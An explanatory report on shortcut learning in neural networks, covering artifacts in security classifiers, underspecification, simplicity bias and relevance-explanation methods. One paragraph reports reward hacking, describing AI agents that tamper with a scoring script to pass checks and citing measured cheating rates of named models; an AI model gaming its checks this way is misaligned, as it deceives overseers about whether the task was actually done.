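# Neural networks that fit quirks of the data instead of the intended task, and the use of explanations to correct them

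## The claim that networks absorb a dataset instead of solving its task

Shortcut learning occurs when a model gets the right answers for reasons unconnected with its task. For example, a neural network meant to recognise malicious software may respond to a trace of how researchers assembled the malicious samples. Its accuracy then stays high on new samples that carry the same trace but drops on samples from elsewhere. Researchers have found the problem in image recognition, medical diagnosis, language processing and computer security. One proposed defence is to compute an explanation for each prediction, which scores how much each part of the input counted for or against the answer.

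*Don't Paint It Black* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) strongly states both the complaint and the remedy. Its four authors, computer-security researchers at TU Braunschweig in Germany, set out to compare explanation methods. They applied these methods to four neural networks from the security literature: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that detects vulnerabilities in source code. In the results, they found artifacts in all four. An artifact is a feature of a dataset that correlates with the label because of how people collected or processed the data, not because of the task. In the conclusion of the June 2019 version, they call it "evident" that the networks "have the tendency to subsume the data rather than solving the underlying task".

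In the revised version, published in 2020, it was only "likely" that the networks "overfit the data rather than solving the underlying task", and the artifacts were "unrelated" to the security task instead of "entirely unrelated", as in 2019. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because an explanation gives only an estimate of which inputs moved a prediction, and it takes a further inference to conclude that the network has not learned the task. "Rather than" is still too strong for the two Android detectors, which partly overfit the data and partly solve the task. The 2019 paper itself traced some of their highest-ranked features to what the malware did, such as sending text messages or intercepting calls.

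The argument consists of a diagnosis, that networks use artifacts, and a prescription, that explanations "need to become an integral part of any deep learning system". One could be right while the other is wrong. The prescription, which the revision kept almost word for word, is broader than the evidence supports. Early on, the 2019 paper calls for explanations only in security systems that use learning, but its conclusion extends this to any deep learning system, based on four networks from one field.

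Even if networks do absorb a dataset instead of solving its task, it would not follow that explanations are the right remedy. Explanations can keep a network on its task only if the scores reflect what the network computes and somebody recognises an artifact and then removes it, because computing an explanation does not change the network. Explanations would also have to be worth using alongside simpler precautions, such as testing the network on data from a second source.

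All four authors later joined the larger team behind *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for common mistakes. It found artifacts of this kind in a fifth of them, well below four out of four, though the count probably misses some, since security researchers mostly treat their models as black boxes and such correlations often go unnoticed. The advice was also milder than before. The paper "generally" recommended explanation techniques, acknowledged their limitations, and presented them as a way to reveal the problem and judge how much it matters.

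### What training and testing measure

All four systems were classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a file or the record of a network connection, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "attack" or "harmless". In a neural network the answer depends on a large number of adjustable values, the parameters, and training is a search for parameters that make the answers agree with the labels in a set of examples. Given n training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, training tries to make the average loss small:

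average loss = (1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here f is the network, and the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the label. The expression does not include the intended task, which is what the builders want the network to do. They can convey that task only through the examples and labels they choose and the way they design the network. Any rule that reproduces the labels makes the loss small.

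A low loss on the training examples could mean very little, so builders keep some examples back and measure the score on those, which is called a held-out test. Usually they split one collection at random, which justifies the assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, presents this assumption, abbreviated "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), as the standard setting for this kind of learning. The random split gives a fair estimate of how the network will do on more data from the same collection, but it also spreads the collection's peculiarities evenly across the training and test sets.

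Arp and colleagues give the example of a network intrusion detector, a system that monitors traffic and flags attacks. If most of the attacks in its training data come from one region of the network, the detector may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of learning what an attack looks like.

An invented example shows how the held-out test can miss this completely. Suppose half of 10,000 recorded connections are attacks, and 95% of the attacks come from one address range, along with 2% of the harmless connections. The rule "flag everything from that range" classifies 4,750 attacks and 4,900 harmless connections correctly, an accuracy of 96.5%. A second detector ignores addresses and examines what each connection does. It catches 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless connections, for an accuracy of 94%. If the builders train on 8,000 connections and hold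 back 2,000, each detector will score about the same on both portions, and the address rule will score higher than the second detector on both. The builders then install the rule on another network, where half the connections are again attacks but only 2% of the attacks come from the old range. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing. The second detector still scores 94% there, provided the attacks are of the same kinds.

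So the builders got no warning from the held-out test, which also ranked the two detectors in the wrong order. A real network may well combine the address with some knowledge of attacks, in which case the fall would be smaller and harder to interpret.

### Shortcuts, overfitting and memorising

The address rule is usually called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped failures from several fields under that name and defined shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass an i.i.d. test. Of the rules that pass, some also work on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically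 from the training data, and these include the intended solution. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail on out-of-distribution data.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position. At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, classifying by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No amount of testing on pictures from the same source could have distinguished these rules, but a test with randomised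 sizes would have ruled out pixel counting.

This definition classifies a rule as a shortcut by where it works and where it fails, not by how the network computes it. Relevance scores can therefore suggest a shortcut, but confirming it requires different data. The definition does not explain why training so often settles on shortcuts when better rules are available.

Two other problems often go by the same names as shortcuts. One is overfitting in the textbook sense. The *Generalization* chapter uses the word for fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* gives a large gap between the model's fit on training and test data as the practical sign of it. An intrusion detector overfits if it learns a coincidence, such as an odd combination of port number and packet length that happened to occur only in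 attacks among the 8,000 training connections. The coincidence does not recur among the 2,000 held-out connections, so the detector's score drops.

Networks can also memorise single examples. A network with enough parameters can reproduce the label of one connection in the traffic data without having found any pattern that covers it, even if the label is a clerical error. The effect on the held-out score depends on what else the network has learned. A detector might memorise a few dozen mislabelled connections and still handle the rest of the traffic well. Memorising can even raise the held-out score if the test set contains near-copies of training examples.

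| What the network relies on | Training examples | Held-out test | Data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidences among the training examples (overfitting) | good | poor | poor |
| Stored answers to single examples (memorising) | good on those examples | depends on what else it learned | depends on what else it learned |
| An artifact of the whole collection (shortcut) | good | good | poor |
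| What the builders intended | good | good | good |

Judged against this table, "overfit" is the wrong word for what Warnecke and colleagues were describing. The 2019 paper already said that the vulnerability detector had "overfitted the given dataset", and the 2020 revision used the word in its main conclusion. If the four networks had overfitted in the ordinary sense, their poor held-out scores would have revealed it without any explanations. Warnecke and colleagues were concerned that artifacts can make a system with good scores appear likely to perform better in practice than it will. Their wording can be defended if "the dataset" means the entire collection, including the test portion, and "the underlying distribution" means all the software in the world. Standard theory does not use the terms that way, and readers who know the textbook meaning will look for a gap between training and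 test scores that may not be there. The word "subsume" was vague, but it did not suggest a different problem.

The choice of word matters because overfitting and shortcuts have different remedies. Builders can reduce overfitting by using a simpler model, penalising complicated fits, or adding more data of the same kind. Adding such data does not remove a shortcut. With a million connections from the same collection, the address rule would still score 96.5%. Geirhos and colleagues note more generally that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because large collections have systematic biases too.

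*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, as when an AI agent that should repair a program tampers with the scoring script. By contrast, a classifier with a shortcut leaves the check alone and passes it with a rule that happens to fit. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

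### An artifact for one purpose, a signal for another

Whether an intrusion detector should use an address range depends on what the detector is for, although this report has so far assumed that it should not. A company under attack this week from a known block of addresses may want a filter that recognises the block, but the same rule is a defect in a detector that a vendor sells to thousands of companies. The data, the network and its parameters could be identical in the two cases.

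Arp and colleagues note that a spurious correlation in one setting may be a valid signal in another, so builders should define the objective in advance and then check whether the correlations the system has learned comply with it. If people state the objective only after looking at the explanations, a critic and a builder can disagree about whether an odd-looking feature is an artifact or a useful signal, with no prior standard to settle the question.

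Geirhos and colleagues recount a medical case with the same structure. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify a scan's hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token in the image. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, knowing the hospital was enough for a fairly good guess. The token is an artifact when the task is diagnosis, though it would be the best feature in the image for an archivist sorting unlabelled scans by hospital.

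A feature that looks strange to people is also not necessarily a quirk of the data. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that in medicine, or where safety is at stake, builders may want a system that does better than people, which can mean using evidence people overlook. A feature that surprises an expert may therefore be an artifact or a discovery, and its relevance score does not distinguish the two.

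The instruction to state the objective first is also hard to follow. Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people use machine learning for such problems. If the builders of an intrusion detector could define malicious behaviour exactly, they could program the definition. They can usually name conditions under which the system has to keep working, such as attacks from addresses absent from the training data or traffic recorded a year later. These conditions don't fully define the task, but they can be tested, and they determine in advance whether relying on an address range is a fault.

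In some cases, whether a network has learned its task is disputable until its builders specify the conditions it must work under. The PDF detector in the 2019 study relied heavily on the presence of JavaScript, which is relevant to security because malicious PDF files often contain it. Warnecke and colleagues still found the result unsatisfying, because a malware author could avoid JavaScript and might then escape detection. The network has learned something useful for sorting malicious files already in circulation, but much less for catching an attacker who knows how the detector works.

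## Why training favours an incidental cue

Part of the reason is statistical, as the intrusion detector example illustrates. Suppose again that half of the recorded connections are attacks. The address range now agrees with the label in 98% of cases, and a genuine cue, the connection's behaviour, agrees with it in 90%. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, meaning that among attacks, and separately among harmless connections, an error in one cue does not change the chance of an error in the other.

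When the address points to an attack, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 0.98/0.02 = 49. When the behaviour does, they rise by 0.90/0.10 = 9. A cue that points the other way divides the odds by the same factor. Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum. With each cue written as +1 for "attack" and −1 for "harmless", the best possible estimate is

log-odds of an attack = 3.89 · address + 2.20 · behaviour

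The usual training loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With enough examples, these weights give the smallest average loss, so training that works properly reaches them. Because the address has the larger weight, 3.89 against 2.20, the model follows it whenever the two cues conflict. The table shows how many of 10,000 connections fall into each of the four possible cases, first in the collection and then on a network where the addresses have become random.

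| Address | Behaviour | Model's answer | In the collection | With random addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 8,820 | 4,500 |
| right | wrong | right | 980 | 500 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 180 | 4,500 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 20 | 500 |

The model scores 98% on the held-out test and 50% on the new network. A model that used only the behaviour would have scored 90% on both.

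The training worked correctly here and produced the best model for the data its builders supplied. A builder who deleted the addresses before training would see the held-out score fall from 98% to 90% and might well put them back. Linear classifiers trained on security data have also picked up artifacts, so the cause is not specific to neural networks.

The model uses the behaviour only to set its confidence. It gives its answer a probability of 99.8% when the cues agree and 84% when they conflict. This lowers the average loss to 0.064, compared with 0.098 for the address alone. Relevance scores based on these weights would be more than half as high for the behaviour as for the address, although no decision in the table depends on the behaviour.

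Adding a second genuine cue, also 90% reliable and independent of the others, changes the outcome, because the two genuine cues have a combined weight of 4.39 and can override the address. The model then scores 98.6% in the collection and still scores 90% when the addresses become random. The damage an artifact does therefore depends on the other cues in the input, which may be why the two Android detectors could use artifacts and still partly solve their task.

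D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of failure structural. They describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, so even an ideal model would have to use the ink to get the best score.

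*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses the same idea to define a spurious feature as one that carries information about the answer during training that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information in deployment. The address range meets both conditions. If the behaviour agreed with the label in every case, however, the address would add no information, and a model could ignore it without losing anything. Networks often use artifacts even in such cases, so the statistical reason is not a complete explanation.

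### Many models with the same score

When an artifact and a genuine cue both fit a dataset perfectly, the data do not determine which one a model should use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the held-out test. The sign of underspecification is that identically trained models behave differently from each other on data from outside the dataset. If the data made every model rely on the artifact, the models would all share the same defect.

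An epidemic is a simple example. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference, so a growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.4 with D = 5 as well as β = 0.25 with D = 20. In a population without immunity, the standard equations predict that about 15% of people will be infectious at the peak in the first case and 48% in the second.

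D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks by training an image classifier called ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the starting parameters. The networks' accuracy on the held-out test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Any two networks disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary test images, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

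These results are good evidence that held-out accuracy doesn't fully determine how a network behaves on other data, but weaker evidence that underspecification causes most of the failures. All fifty networks lost roughly 56 points to pixelation, and changing the seed moved that loss by only a few points. On ObjectNet their accuracies hardly differed, and networks that are wrong three times out of four will often disagree with one another. As the paper acknowledges, changing the seed explores only a few of the possible models, so models could vary more than these fifty did.

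The paper's language experiment is a closer example of shortcut learning. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Someone choosing among them by their scores on held-out data would have had almost no indication of which one relied most on gender.

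Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately searched for alternative models by training several networks together and penalising any two that responded to the same small changes in the input. On questions about photographs, this produced three networks that gave identical answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Ordinary training might never have found all three, but their existence is enough to support the paper's conclusion that builders cannot tell from held-out accuracy which model will work elsewhere unless they add an assumption of their own.

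### What gradient training adds

When several rules are equally good, training tends to favour the ones it reaches quickly. Gradient descent starts from random parameters, computes how the loss would change with each of them, and moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from one batch of examples at a time.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural network training to end at simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured it with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. The photographs alone were enough for 95.4% accuracy, yet four standard image networks trained on the combined images relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs between the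 classes had no effect on the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

The digit was a slightly better cue than the photograph, so the statistical reason could partly explain this result, but a second experiment rules it out. Each input was a list of numbers. A single threshold on one of them predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers predicted it perfectly, but only with six thresholds, because the classes alternated in seven bands along its range. Networks scored 100% on the test without the simple cue, but with it they used only that cue and scored about 95%, even after the researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. These same networks got 98% to almost 100% of the training examples right, apparently by memorising the exceptions to the simple cue, which any of the perfect cues would have explained.

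Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, in which the weight on the simple cue grows while the weight on the complex one barely changes. All of these datasets are artificial. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that artifacts in real datasets are simple in the same sense, but their experiments do not test this.

Gradient starvation is a possible mechanism. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) built a theory around it. Under cross-entropy, each example contributes a gradient in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. In the two-cue example, this probability starts at 0.5 for every connection. Once the model has learned the address, the probability falls to 0.02 for the 98% of connections that the address classifies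 correctly. The average gradient on the behaviour's weight drops from 0.40 to 0.03, and half of that 0.03 comes from the 2% of connections that the address gets wrong. Without those exceptions, the gradient would keep shrinking as the model became more confident, and the model might never learn the genuine cue.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified, linearised network with two coupled features of unequal strength. Their clearest demonstration uses two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. A network learned a curved boundary between them, using both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network ignored one of the coordinates. Longer training, a different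 optimiser and the usual measures against overfitting did not correct this.

The paper's result on coloured digits is more striking but harder to interpret. The task was to tell digits below five from the rest. Colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test. A penalty on large outputs, which stops the model from becoming confident so quickly, raised this to 68.4%. However, a quarter of the labels in this benchmark are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts at most 75% of them, and colour was the better cue in training. The failure would therefore follow from the arithmetic of the two-cue example, even without starvation. Researchers can also tune their settings on the benchmark's test data, so Pezeshki and colleagues caution against reading too much into the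 score.

The network improved by the penalty had learned the digits' shape as well as their colour, and it still followed colour when the researchers showed it coloured images without digits. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but once the arrows supply the right answers, training no longer pushes the network towards learning chess.

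Starvation is only part of the mechanism. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks and found that they learn the features of large clusters of examples faster and also give them more weight once training is complete. With squared error as the loss, the penalty on large outputs did not shift the boundary between the classes. For example, if two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data, each with a variance of 0.5 and with centres at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, their formula gives the large cluster's feature a weight of 0.66 and the small one's 0.09. With no variance inside the clusters, both would get 1. Much of this again has a statistical cause, since these are the weights of the best linear fit. Gradient descent contributes the difference in speed.

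A network may also favour a cue because it is easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated inputs from a core feature that predicted the label correctly in 90% of cases and a shortcut that did so in 85%, then amplified the shortcut by a factor of 64. This scaling does not change how much the statistically best classifier relies on the shortcut. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on it more than the best classifier did, and the excess grew with depth. In one example the excess was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1.

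Gradient descent may favour an amplified shortcut because amplification speeds up learning in two ways. Amplifying an input 64 times makes the first updates to its weight 64 times larger, and a given change in that weight moves the output 64 times as far. The shortcut's contribution therefore initially grows several thousand times as fast as the core feature's. Linear models largely corrected for this by the end of training. Hermann and colleagues prove, with some approximations, that among wide two-layer networks, linear ones have no such bias but those with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, do. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, so the proof shows that the bias exists, but the evidence that it can be large comes from the experiments.

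The effect also appeared in photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, where networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. When the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour, the networks got better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings.

### Theory from 2026

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can favour an incidental cue even when a genuine cue predicts the label perfectly. In its task, the label depends on whether two input bits differ. Neither bit alone carries information about the label, so the network has little to learn from them in the first steps of training. A third bit usually agrees with the label. A two-layer network trained by SGD learns this third bit first, and exponentially fast. Most examples are then so far on the correct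 side of the boundary that learning slows down, and the genuine rule stays suppressed.

The theorem covers an extreme case, in which exceptions to the shortcut become rarer as the inputs get longer. Accuracy then approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, even when the network has enough data that it would learn the genuine rule if the third bit were absent. When the share of exceptions stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the genuine rule but also keeps the shortcut.

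*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, for a different simplified model, that the spurious feature leads early in training. There is less agreement about SGD. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that gradient descent favours shortcuts when every step uses all the examples, but that the noise from small batches makes it favour core features. This may be compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which requires very large batches and so leaves little noise.

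Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring in the amount of data. They treat a network as a compressor that pays once to describe its rule and then again, at every example, for the rule's errors:

total cost = length of the rule + N · excess cost per example

Suppose a genuine rule is perfect but takes 1,000 bits more to describe than an address rule that is right 98% of the time. Correcting the address rule's errors takes about 0.14 bits per connection, so the genuine rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 7,000 connections. More data of the same kind can therefore remove a shortcut, provided the genuine rule predicts better and the data includes exceptions to the shortcut. Where the artifact predicts better, as in the two-cue example, more data strengthens the preference for it.

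Marty and colleagues also predict that a robust model may stop being robust when trained on a great deal of data, because training then favours complicated cues that reveal where each example came from, as the hospital markings did in the pneumonia scans. When they tested the theory on coloured digits with added watermarks, the networks moved from one feature to the next in the order it predicted.

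### Where in a network the shortcut arises

These accounts differ on whether a network with a shortcut has failed to learn the genuine cue or has learned it but does not use it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined this question layer by layer. They trained four types of image network on pairs of datasets that differed only in an added artifact: a digit blended into the corner of a photograph, a background that matched the type of bird, or a link between gender and hair colour in portraits. When a strong digit matched the label in almost every training image, the error on clean test images rose from 7% to 52% in one network, but only from 2% to 12% in another.

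The researchers divided each network into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on clean data and others on data with the artifact, in parallel, so that everything else about the training stayed the same. No single block accounted for the whole rise in error. The blocks before the last one were mainly responsible for encoding the artifact. Some networks encoded the digit fairly early, while gender was encoded mainly just before the final layer. The final layer dropped the genuine cue. When only that layer learned from clean data, 67% to 88% of the added error disappeared.

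These networks still contained much of the information they needed but did not use it at the last step. This fault is milder than the one in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, where the complex cue had no effect on the output. One likely reason is that the networks had been trained on ImageNet before they were trained on data with the artifact, so they already had useful visual features. A malware detector trained from scratch starts without useful features. The location of the shortcut also varied with the dataset and the type of network, so Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that a single method of repairing particular layers will work everywhere.

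### Real patterns that look meaningless to people

Some researchers argue instead that the patterns are real and only look meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, made this case about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The paper traced them to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a change too small for people to notice can reverse. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether such features are a proper object of scientific study or artifacts of how networks process data, rather than of the dataset itself.

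MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes an experiment consistent with this interpretation. Brandon Carter and colleagues gradually removed parts of an image to find the smallest portion that still produced a confident answer. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, stayed confident with 95% of the image removed. For larger photographs, a network could reach over 90% confidence mainly from the borders. The remaining portions made no sense to people. These signals are valid within the datasets, so accuracy tests cannot reveal them. Carter blames the datasets more than the models.

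Supporters of this view accept most of the criticism of shortcuts. They agree that networks use patterns people would not use, that held-out tests miss this, and that performance can collapse where the patterns no longer hold. But they reject the claims that the network has misread its data and that a pattern must be spurious because nobody can make sense of it. The two-cue example supports them on the first point, since the address agreed with the label in 98% of cases. They are also right on the second, since a feature that surprises an expert may be a discovery.

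But a pattern that is real in one dataset may not hold in others, and the builders of a detector need to know how far it extends. The view also does not cover every case. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a simple cue that was 95% accurate, even though the same training data contained more complex cues that were 100% accurate. The 2019 claim that networks have a "tendency" to absorb their data is right about the networks themselves only when the data contained a better cue that they could have learned. When an artifact is the best predictor in a dataset, any accurate learning method would use it, and the fault lies in the data.

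## How explanations of a prediction are computed and compared

A model f gives the score f(x) to the label it chooses for an input x = (x₁, …, x_d). An explanation of this score is a relevance vector r = (r₁, …, r_d), with one number for each input feature, positive if the feature counted towards the label and negative if it counted against it. For a network connection flagged as an attack, the vector might contain 0.6 for the address, 0.4 for the packet length and −0.1 for the port. Each vector explains only one prediction, so finding a shortcut requires computing vectors for many inputs and checking which features repeatedly have high relevance.

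Methods use different mathematical definitions of "counted towards". The revised version of Warnecke and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compares six methods that work on all the kinds of network in the four security systems it studies. Three are white-box methods, which compute relevance from the network's parameters, and three are black-box methods, which use only the network's outputs for altered inputs. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of explanations in computer security by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, instead uses "white-box" for models that people can read directly, such as decision trees.

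### Methods that use the parameters

The simplest method, Gradients, sets rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes with feature i. One backward pass through the network computes this for all features.

A small function shows how the methods differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ + x₁, where x₁ = 1 means that an app sends text messages and x₂ = 1 means that it starts when the phone does. Sending messages raises the score on its own, but starting with the phone raises it only if the app also sends messages. The score is 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ + 1 and x₁, so Gradients gives (2, 1) at (1, 1). These numbers add up to 3, more than the score of 2, because the product x₁·x₂ is counted in full for both features.

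Gradients can also be too small. Suppose f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so either feature alone can bring the score to its maximum. At (1, 1), a slight change in either feature does not change the score, so Gradients gives (0, 0) even though the score is 1.

Integrated Gradients (IG) avoids both problems by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a vector of zeros, to the input:

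rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α, so the derivatives of the first function are α + 1 and α. IG averages them along the line and gives (1.5, 0.5), which adds up to 2, the change in the score between the baseline and the input. For the second function it gives (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to 1. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 points for most systems and 256 for the one that reads source code.

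The sum matters because it lets each score be read as a portion of the change in the network's output. In the example of the flagged connection, the scores add up to 0.9. If the detector's score also rose 0.9 above the baseline, the address accounts for two-thirds of the rise. Such a share means little with plain gradients, which can add up to more than the change in the score or to zero. The sum also helps check the computation, since a wrong total can mean that the program averaged over too few points.

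A correct sum does not guarantee a correct explanation, because many other pairs of numbers also add up to 2. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), an app that already sends messages, IG gives (0, 1), and the feature that seemed three times as important as the other has no relevance. Both results are correct, because each explains the change from its own baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. The total relevance should stay the same in every layer. Warnecke (2024), in *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, his doctoral thesis, gives the rule for a basic network as

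rᵢ = Σₗ [ oᵢ·wᵢₗ / (Σₚ oₚ·wₚₗ + ε) ] · rₗ

Here oᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢₗ is the weight of its connection to unit l in the next layer, and rₗ is the relevance that unit l has already received. Each unit passes its relevance back to earlier units in proportion to what they contributed to it. The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero but makes the total slightly inexact.

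A network with two hidden units can compute the first example function for inputs of 0 and 1. Unit a outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), unit b outputs max(0, x₁), and the final score is a + b. At (1, 1) both units output 1, so LRP gives each of them half of the final score of 2. LRP then assigns unit b's share to x₁ and splits unit a's share evenly between x₁ and x₂, which again gives (1.5, 0.5).

This result depends on how LRP treats the constant −1 in unit a, called a bias. The rule above leaves biases out of the denominator. If the denominator includes the bias, both inputs receive 1 from unit a, and the explanation becomes (2, 1), which equals the gradient multiplied by the input. The bias receives the remaining relevance of −1. Two implementations of LRP can therefore give different rankings for the same network.

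### Methods that only query the model

LIME creates altered copies of the input by setting randomly chosen features to 0, and asks the model for its score on each copy. It then fits a linear function g to these scores by minimising

Σⱼ π(x̃ⱼ) · (f(x̃ⱼ) − g(x̃ⱼ))²

where x̃ⱼ is the j-th copy and the weight π(x̃ⱼ) depends on how similar the copy is to the original. The coefficients of g are the relevance scores.

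The example has only four possible copies. The score is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and 2 at (1, 1). With equal weights and no constant term, the best linear fit has coefficients of 1.33 and 0.33, which add up to 1.67 instead of 2 because no linear function can reproduce the product. The coefficients also depend on which copies are randomly drawn. They are 2 and 0 if (1, 0) is missing, and 1 and 1 if (0, 1) is missing. A detector with 100 features has about 10³⁰ possible copies, and Warnecke and colleagues drew 500 for each explanation.

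SHAP fits a linear function in the same way but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among cooperating players. Here the features are the players:

rᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that exclude feature i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The result is the average amount that feature i adds to the score across every possible order of adding the features. In the example, if x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 2. The average is therefore 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

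IG and Shapley values agree here, but not in general. For f = x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), IG gives (0.67, 0.33) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs sum to 1, as required. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so for large inputs SHAP has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

LEMNA, which its inventors designed for security systems, replaces the single linear function with a weighted mixture of K of them:

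f(x) ≈ Σₖ πₖ · (βₖ·x + εₖ)

Each βₖ is a list of coefficients, πₖ is the weight of that linear function, and εₖ is random noise. A mixture can follow a curved decision boundary more closely than one linear function. LEMNA also penalises differences between the coefficients of neighbouring features, which suits sequences such as program code, where several adjacent instructions may do one job together. Warnecke and colleagues used three linear functions and 500 altered copies.

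### Six criteria

Nobody has a list of correct relevance scores for a trained network, so Warnecke and colleagues judged the methods by indirect criteria. Descriptive accuracy measures whether the features at the top of a ranking matter to the model. The tester removes the k most relevant features and records the score for the model's original answer:

DAₖ(x) = f(x with its k most relevant features set to 0)

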